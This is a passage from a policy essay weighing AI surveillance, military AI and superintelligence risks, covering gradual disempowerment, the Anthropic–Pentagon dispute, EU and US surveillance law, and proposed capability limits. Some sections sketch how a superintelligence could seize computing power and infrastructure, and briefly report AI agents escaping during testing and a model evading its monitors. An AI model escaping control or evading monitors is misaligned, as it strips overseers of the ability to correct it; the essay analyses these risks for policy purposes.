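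AI might not protect a regime from losing a war, because its enemies would have AI too. Caplan sees a world government as the great political danger because it would have no rivals. In 2008 he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand (Econlib, 2008). He admitted that the estimate involved a lot of guesswork, and it predates today's AI.

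The founder's AI would also have to follow his wishes for centuries, through many upgrades, but developers cannot yet verify the goals of the models they release today. A lasting AI dictatorship therefore requires people to solve much of the same problem that would lead to an AI takeover if left unsolved. Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the risk of an AI takeover, but could make this kind of dictatorship easier to build. Surveillance and automated force could well make a dictatorship much harder to overthrow for decades, but the case that it would be permanent is far weaker, unless one state came to dominate all the others.

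### Harms that add up

A catastrophe might also happen without anyone seizing power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. She compares the second to climate change, in which each emission does little harm but the total may do irreversible damage.

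Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments of every kind watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what is happening, and governments busy with their own crises cannot respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

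Most of this is possible, and parts of it have precedents. An irreversible collapse is much harder to believe. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread worldwide. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. After COVID-19, economies recovered and trade resumed. If the chain of events ended in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, recovery might be impossible, but then that final event would account for most of the risk.

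The scenario's sociology is also open to question. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in it makes matters worse and that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries and she expects citizens to resist surveillance. But in her account, resistance only leads governments to watch citizens more closely. Resistance has sometimes made governments back down, and a forecast that leaves out those cases will be too pessimistic.

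Even a temporary collapse would be a disaster. The accumulative hypothesis also gives people worried about extinction a reason to care about institutions, because a society that trusts its courts and news media can respond better to a dangerous AI or any other crisis. But the hypothesis gives little support for treating surveillance as the main cause, since surveillance is one of several pressures in Kasirzadeh's scenario and a cyberattack triggers the final collapse.

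### When states no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that requires neither a plot nor a sudden collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy and because these systems cannot run without them. The paper suggests that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen it end.

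For a government, the dependence takes several forms:

| What the state needs | The influence this gives people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's work | The state gains from keeping them educated and productive | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, and their families live among the public | Automated forces replace them and predict unrest |
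| Officials and judges | They use their own judgement in applying the law | AI drafts, interprets and applies the law |

States that live on oil revenue show what may happen when governments depend less on their citizens. They need less tax from them and can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues argue that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies after about two generations.

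The process begins with ordinary competition. Firms that let AI make their decisions do better than those that wait for people, and states that automate their defence gain an advantage over those that don't. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, but if AI replaced most workers, that share would fall towards zero. Firms that gained from the change would use their wealth to lobby against limits on it. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them.

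Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime could fall and public services could improve at first, while people lost the ability to change how their country was run. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy, until people struggled to meet basic needs in a rich economy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process, in which AI replaces workers, who then cannot afford what they need to survive.

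A government could break that chain by paying everyone an income, but this would not restore people's influence, because they would depend on a state that no longer needed anything from them. Surveillance matters more here than in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because people who have lost the power to strike can still protest or rebel, and AI might allow the state to stop them before they begin.

The argument depends heavily on people failing to act while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this objection that the pressures on each part of society spill over into the others. For example, people might look to the state to protect their economic power while the companies replacing them used their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Jedlička thinks this account underestimates how much conflict there would be. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which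 an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Norway also gives reason for doubt, since it has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a democracy because it had strong institutions before the oil money arrived. However, Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers, so it doesn't show whether a democracy would survive without that need.

Voters would lose their influence gradually. For some years they would still have votes and economic importance, which they could use to secure a share in the ownership of AI or legal limits on automated policing. Their success would depend largely on noticing the danger in time, which could be hard if the early years looked like prosperity. The first steps of the gradual path seem more plausible than those of a coup, because they need only incentives that already exist, but its end point is just as speculative.

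### Military competition

In an arms race, each side has a reason to cut testing short, because a rival that tests less may deploy sooner. Kritski and Almeida write in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (2026) that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks of advanced AI, but each worries that its own restraint would help the other.

The American military has made speed an official goal. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War), announced an AI strategy that calls the change "a race", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) orders the teams running its leading projects to demonstrate progress every month and to have users show a first version within six months. The department's *Release of the War Department’s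 AI Acceleration Strategy* lists AI-powered swarms and "battle management agents" among these projects. Hegseth named testing and evaluation, along with contracting and data-sharing rules, among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". "We are blowing up these barriers," he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

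This is good evidence of pressure to test less, but it doesn't show that any particular system has skipped a test. The six-month deadline is for a demonstration, not for use in battle.

Competition could also remove the people who would notice a failure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will conclude that faster and perhaps cheaper AI should replace human operators, and that military operations will then become too complex for people to oversee. It asks whether AI in control of dangerous weapons could leave room for people to disobey. In 1983, a Soviet computer system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack.

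The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may leave less time to respond to a crisis. It adds that if AI becomes far more powerful, weak oversight could turn into loss of control, and the AI itself would become the threat.

A permanent loss of human control to AI would require a misaligned system that could plan far ahead and defeat the people trying to stop it. A program that tracks a tank on video has no plans of its own, so if it fails, it may kill the wrong people but will not take control of anyone. Faulty military AI could help start a nuclear war, but people would still control whatever survived. An AI agent that coordinated a whole battle would be closer to the kind of system required than a guided drone is, but no public evidence shows that any military has such an agent.

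A superintelligence might not need anyone to give it weapons. In the takeover Kasirzadeh outlines, it first acquires computing power, then spreads through economic networks and infrastructure. A system able to do that could probably also break into weapons that people had tried to keep from it. Banning autonomous weapons would therefore do little to stop the most capable AI. A ban would help more against a weaker misaligned system that could take over only if an army had already connected it to weapons.

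Military competition may do more to raise superintelligence risk by making governments unwilling to slow AI development. Kritski and Almeida write that being first to superintelligence is now seen as a matter of survival and deterrence. A government that believes this will hesitate to stop its own companies, even if their safety researchers advise it. Rivalry between states is therefore a cause of both military AI risk and superintelligence risk, even if no autonomous weapon attacks its owners.

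### When reducing one danger increases another

Reducing one of the two dangers would often reduce the other, but they aren't simply stages of one problem. Some proposals for preventing catastrophe would strengthen the tools that critics of surveillance most fear.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Bostrom, 2019) provides the clearest example. Suppose someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city with materials that anyone can buy. If one person in a million would do it whatever the punishment, that makes about 8,000 people worldwide. States would have to catch them while they were preparing, which would require watching everyone.

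Bostrom imagines each person wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and alert an officer to anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, watching eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, and Bostrom estimates that the whole world could be covered for less than 1% of its output. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

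Bostrom offers no overall verdict on whether the world should build such a system. He concedes that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. He also says that it would take many years to build, while the warning might come only days ahead. A government could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, but the next government would then inherit a complete apparatus of control.

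*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that it is not clear that technology must keep advancing. The first reply is not enough, because Bostrom's argument needs only a very small number of such people. The second is more useful for AI. Training the most capable models currently takes huge data centres that only a few companies and governments can afford, so inspectors could monitor those buildings without monitoring everyone else. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help much against dangers from competing states, and thinks it might make matters worse.

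Limits on superintelligence would currently apply to only a few organisations. If people learned to build a dangerous AI on ordinary computers, enforcing a ban would mean monitoring what millions of people do at home, which would conflict severely with civil liberties. People who fear mass surveillance therefore have their own reason to want limits on superintelligence early.

International enforcement raises a similar worry. Caplan warned in 2008 that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, and that this might be the greater threat. 80,000 Hours also notes that institutions for monitoring dangerous technology could centralise power, which totalitarians might then capture. A treaty that let inspectors into data centres would fall far short of a world government, but its negotiators would still have to decide who controls the inspectors and what else they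 may look for.

Limiting who can use powerful AI involves a different trade-off. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying or restricting broad access to capabilities that give attackers an advantage. Fewer criminals would have them, but so would fewer people who might resist a coup, and the strongest systems would stay with a handful of companies and agencies. Releasing everything openly would spread power more widely but also give the same tools to anyone who wanted to attack a power grid.

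Treating AI as a security matter makes this concentration more likely. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence will turn first to its military and intelligence agencies, which already have experts and secure buildings. They would gain money and early access to the best models, and a reason to keep both secret. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues called on companies to do nearly the opposite and disclose their training data and model designs.

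Fear can lead governments to restrict a dangerous technology or to develop it. Kritski and Almeida argue that fear builds support for controls, as it did for the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. But fear of a German atomic bomb also led physicists to urge the United States to work on a bomb of its own. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such AI exists. If he is right, people who warn about superintelligence need to consider how frightened governments will respond.

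Two safety requirements for a military AI conflict. It should refuse orders that would further a coup, such as an order to fire on the parliament, but it should also let people correct it or switch it off so that they don't lose control of it. Developers could resolve most of this conflict by building a system that may decline to act but never resists being shut down. Someone would still have to decide which orders it should refuse, and a ruler planning a coup would want to make that decision himself.

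Kasirzadeh would put the most advanced AI under central control, as with nuclear materials, to guard against a sudden takeover by superintelligence. For harms that accumulate, she would also have many separate bodies each monitor their own sector and share what they find. For high-risk uses, including military ones, the Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review and audit logs, which record what a system did. If the logs also recorded who gave each instruction, they could help investigators catch both a misaligned AI and an official plotting to misuse one, as long as that official did not control the investigators.

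## What has been done about each danger, and has it worked?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years and have discussed superintelligence at length for about three. Neither effort has produced much binding law. There is more binding law on surveillance, at least in Europe. The obstacles differ for each danger, which affects where more effort would help.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

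Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs through separate agreements called protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Requiring consensus can help, because armed forces are more likely to obey limits that their own governments accepted. In 1995 the parties used the same procedure to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies had fielded them widely. But consensus also lets countries that are building a weapon veto rules about it.

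Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the parties weakened a plan for such rules during their five-day meeting in November 2026 to review the convention. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the plan was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for the parties to "negotiate" an instrument but no longer required it to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that verb and to a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

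A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text on autonomous weapons. The participating countries will decide only afterward whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

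The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. The ambassador has a point, because the experts must now produce a text. But either the United States or Russia can still refuse to make it binding in 2028, and by then the drones in Ukraine will have had two more years of development.

Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Campaigners and willing governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster bombs outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Most countries did give up mines, but in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the ban because they feared an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons without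 the main military powers could make the weapons less acceptable and harder to sell, but it would do little to restrain the armies most likely to use them.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered Lavender or Maven, which are decision-support systems. Rules for such systems would need to specify how much time and information the approving officer must have, and the mandate agreed in Geneva does not require the experts to write such rules.

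### Anthropic's two limits

A company that sells AI to an army can also set conditions on its use. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She noted that the limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

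In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that Claude, the company's AI model, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

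The Pentagon's objection was about who decides. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its side, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company if they needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer with minutes to stop an attack would have good reason to dislike that. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

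On 9 January, Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include the words "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without limits. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

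Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave those that already relied on them, such as the Pentagon, up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a risk under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

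### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress requires challenges under one of the two laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin heard the other case in California.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision on military purchasing that dates from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
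| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Cancels one designation and blocks the government-wide ban and the contractors' boycott | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems |

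Lin found the government's evidence thin. Its whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, part of which assumed that Anthropic had a "backdoor" into Claude once the military had installed it. Anthropic showed that it had none. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It then argued that it could not trust Anthropic, mainly because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and to a hearing before the penalty. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company.

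The two judges in the D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic could pose a risk even without a backdoor, because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the military cannot keep using an old version for ever. They accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

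The difference between the two laws explains much of this, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the difference does not explain why, in the same dispute, Lin saw retaliation and the majority saw a failed negotiation. The majority is right that a refused contract term would have been reason enough to drop Anthropic as a supplier, but that would not explain why Hegseth forbade a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. Lin had that order before her and blocked it.

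Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought the 2018 law was about deception and sabotage, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the court to reconsider. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government. In a statement from the institute, its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a serious argument about democracy, but it justifies changing suppliers more easily than penalizing a company for having refused.

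Neither ruling is final. Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for all the court's active judges to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, since the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

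### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three "red lines" for the use of OpenAI's technology: it may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

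The Intercept (2026) observed that OpenAI had offered no proof of its claims about its Pentagon agreement, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the promise about domestic surveillance misleading at best. Sam Altman's announcement suggests how the Pentagon could accept terms from OpenAI that it had apparently refused Anthropic. He wrote that the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy". A limit that only repeats the law places no new restriction on the Pentagon, and it weakens whenever the law does.

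On 1 May the Pentagon cleared eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon said the companies had accepted "any lawful use", the Miami Herald reports. Michael told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that about 90% of the military's classified work, including everything in Maven, had moved off Claude by September. He said the change had "been great" and that users preferred the newer ChatGPT models.

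Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI on the terms it wanted. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which other suppliers will have noticed. The refusal did bring the issue of AI and domestic surveillance before the public and two courts. But even if the limits had held, they would not have protected anyone under surveillance outside the United States. Nor would they have protected people in Minab, because Claude was used there to support human decisions.

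### Surveillance law in Europe and the United States

The European Union has gone furthest in writing limits into law. Its AI Act has banned several kinds of surveillance since February 2025. Nobody may indiscriminately scrape pictures from the internet or security cameras to build a facial-recognition database, or use AI to read emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans certain kinds of social scoring, software that infers a person's race, religion or sexual orientation from their face or body, and predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

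Live facial recognition by police in public places is also illegal, with exceptions. Police may use it to look for a missing person or a victim of trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify those who attended with facial recognition. Live scanning would have been hard to defend under the EU's ban on live facial recognition, because attending a march is not a serious crime. But the EU ban covers only identification in real time or nearly so. Police may still record a crowd and search the footage later, which counts as "high-risk" and is subject to stricter rules. Those rules are not yet in force, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the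 duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The AI Act's exemption for purely military and national-security systems leaves a larger gap. EU countries insisted on it because they wanted to keep control of those matters. An intelligence agency can therefore do things that the Act bans the police from doing. European courts can still review such surveillance under human-rights law, but the Act's rules on testing and record-keeping don't apply to exempt systems.

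The United States has no comparable federal law and relies on the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires a warrant for a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain a person's past movements from a phone company. Agencies can often buy similar data instead. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for commercially available data. ICE's purchases from LexisNexis show that buying data was still routine in 2026. A bill to close this gap, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

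A second gap concerns messages. Congress created Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect the messages Americans exchange with those foreigners, and FBI agents have searched the collection for Americans by name. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie, and Congress extended Section 702 until April 2026 without the requirement. Later that year a federal judge in New York ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching one defendant's messages in this way, though she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

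These gaps determine what a contract for "any lawful use" permits. If an agency can lawfully buy records of millions of people's movements and browsing, such a contract lets it analyze them with a language model. Anthropic's condition would have prohibited this, at least at the scale of mass surveillance, and a statute could prohibit it for every supplier.

### Bans, licences and limits for advanced AI

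The most ambitious American proposal on superintelligence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The main objection, stated in the article's headline, is that a list of precursors can easily cover products already in use. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also need a careful definition, because AI already does a substantial share of the research at the leading laboratories.

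Neither ban is law. A ban in one country would also not stop developers elsewhere, but American companies currently lead, so even a US ban alone could delay development.

In June 2026 an executive order from the Trump administration called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not require licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

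This is the best evidence so far that a government can hold back a frontier model when it wants to, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone is safer. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell what officials test for or what a company has to fix. Checks before release would also miss a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in May.

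Some binding rules exist, but they leave most of the judgement to developers. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. After its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, California adopted a milder law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

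The newest proposal comes from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who suggested on 30 November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

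A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower is better. The measure is cheap to compute, and it improves fairly smoothly as developers train larger models on more text, so a laboratory could see a limit approaching.

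Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The last objection is the most worrying. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. It can also cause misalignment, so a poorly chosen limit could make misalignment more likely.

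A private agreement also carries legal risk. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal pact among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Officials could grant one fairly easily, but the companies would still have to trust one another, and Chinese laboratories, to keep to the limit.

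### Where more effort could work, and for which danger

Of the three problems, surveillance looks like the one where extra effort is most likely to change something. A legislature can restrict its own police without waiting for a rival country, as Europe has done, and in 2024 the American warrant requirement fell one vote short of passing the House. Autonomous weapons look hardest, because each military power fears that the others will go ahead. Superintelligence presents the same difficulty, but only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, and the events of June show that Washington can make at least one of them comply. Progress there could be quick if the government wanted it.

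A few measures would help with surveillance, war and superintelligence at once. The most useful may be requiring organisations to show evidence to independent inspectors. The Pentagon has withheld its report on Minab, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative about its research. Congress could require both kinds of disclosure, in secret session where necessary. Inspectors would also need the power to delay the use of a system, or they would only learn of failures afterwards.

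Legal protection for people who refuse or warn would also help. An engineer who reports that a targeting tool relies on outdated data needs much the same protection as one who reports that a new model is evading its monitors. Protecting companies is harder. If the government can punish a supplier for refusing to assist with mass surveillance, it can also punish one for refusing to hand over a model that the supplier thinks is out of control. Yet few people would want a company to decide national policy through its terms of service. A law that let suppliers openly refuse a use, and let agencies turn to other suppliers, would address both concerns.

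Other measures help with only one danger. Requiring a warrant for purchased data would do almost nothing to prevent a misaligned superintelligence. Capping AI capability at today's level would leave governments with language models that can already read a country's messages for a modest sum. Licensing could even worsen surveillance, because it gives the state power over companies whose help it wants for spying and war. Publishing the licensing criteria and letting a court review each decision would reduce that risk.

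| Measure | Who can block it | Legal force | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Any of the 128 parties | Undecided until at least 2028 | A two-year mandate to draft an instrument |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | The Pentagon, by changing supplier | Contract only | Claude is out of the Pentagon's systems; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| OpenAI's red lines | The Pentagon, if it reads "lawful" broadly | Contract only | No public proof that they add to existing law |
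| EU bans on some AI surveillance | EU lawmakers, who can amend the Act; national-security agencies are exempt | Binding | In force since February 2025; rules for high-risk systems postponed |
| US warrant rule for purchased data | Either house of Congress, or a presidential veto | None | Passed the House in 2024 and died in the Senate |
| US warrant rule for searches of Americans' messages | Either house of Congress, or a presidential veto | None from Congress; one trial judge has required a warrant | Failed on a tied House vote in 2024 |
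| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Either house of Congress, or a presidential veto | None unless enacted | Introduced in September 2026 |
| US access to models before release | The president, who can revoke the order | Voluntary on paper, with export controls behind it | Two Anthropic models withdrawn for 19 days; criteria secret |
| Limits agreed between laboratories | Any leading laboratory that declines; possibly the courts | None | Proposed in November 2026; no agreed measure |

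## How should a present harm be weighed against an uncertain catastrophe?

Nobody can put equal effort into every measure that might reduce these dangers, so each legislator, donor or researcher has to decide what to do next. One common method is to estimate how much good a little more effort would do:

$$\text{value of extra effort}=\text{harm at stake}\times\text{share of that harm the effort prevents}$$

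When the harm is uncertain, preventing a share of it means lowering its probability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written to help people choose careers, breaks the estimate into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

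Suppose a problem kills 20,000 people a year and the groups fighting it have $100 million. Another $10 million would increase their funding by 10%. If that solved 1% of the problem, it would save 200 lives. If the groups already had $1 billion, the same $10 million would increase their funding by only 1%. If each percentage increase in funding still solved the same share of the problem, the money would save about 20 lives.

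The formula ranks problems by how much good the next unit of effort would do, rather than by their overall importance. Immunising children does enormous good, but governments and large foundations already pay for most of it, so another donor may achieve more elsewhere. Similarly, someone can believe that superintelligence is the gravest danger and still think the next million dollars should fund work against surveillance harms.

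The way people define a problem can also bias the comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow problem, chosen because it is promising, tends to rank above a broad one. It would be unfair to compare superintelligence risk as a whole with the errors of a single facial-recognition app.

A common unit for comparing the two harms is harder to find. The framework includes rough exchange rates between extinction risk, economic output, the incomes of the poorest people and years of healthy life, but none for privacy or freedom. Counting only deaths leaves out most of what critics of surveillance object to.

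### An invented example

Suppose $10 million could pay for either of two projects. All the numbers here are invented. The first project cuts a yearly toll of 20,000 deaths by 1%, which saves 200 lives. The second cuts the probability that a superintelligence kills 8 billion people by one in a million. In expectation, it saves

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000=8{,}000\ \text{lives}$$

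The second project looks 40 times better, although it will almost certainly make no difference. The two projects would be equally good if the second cut the probability of catastrophe by only 2.5 in 100 million, or if the first kept saving 200 lives a year for 40 years, as a good law might.

No experiment could distinguish a reduction of one in a million from a reduction of 2.5 in 100 million, so a donor has to calculate the reduction from other estimates. Suppose the risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and that doubling a year's AI safety funding would remove a hundredth of that risk. Another $10 million is about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, so it would reduce the probability by nearly three in a million. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% would get a reduction of about five in 100 million, which is still above break-even.

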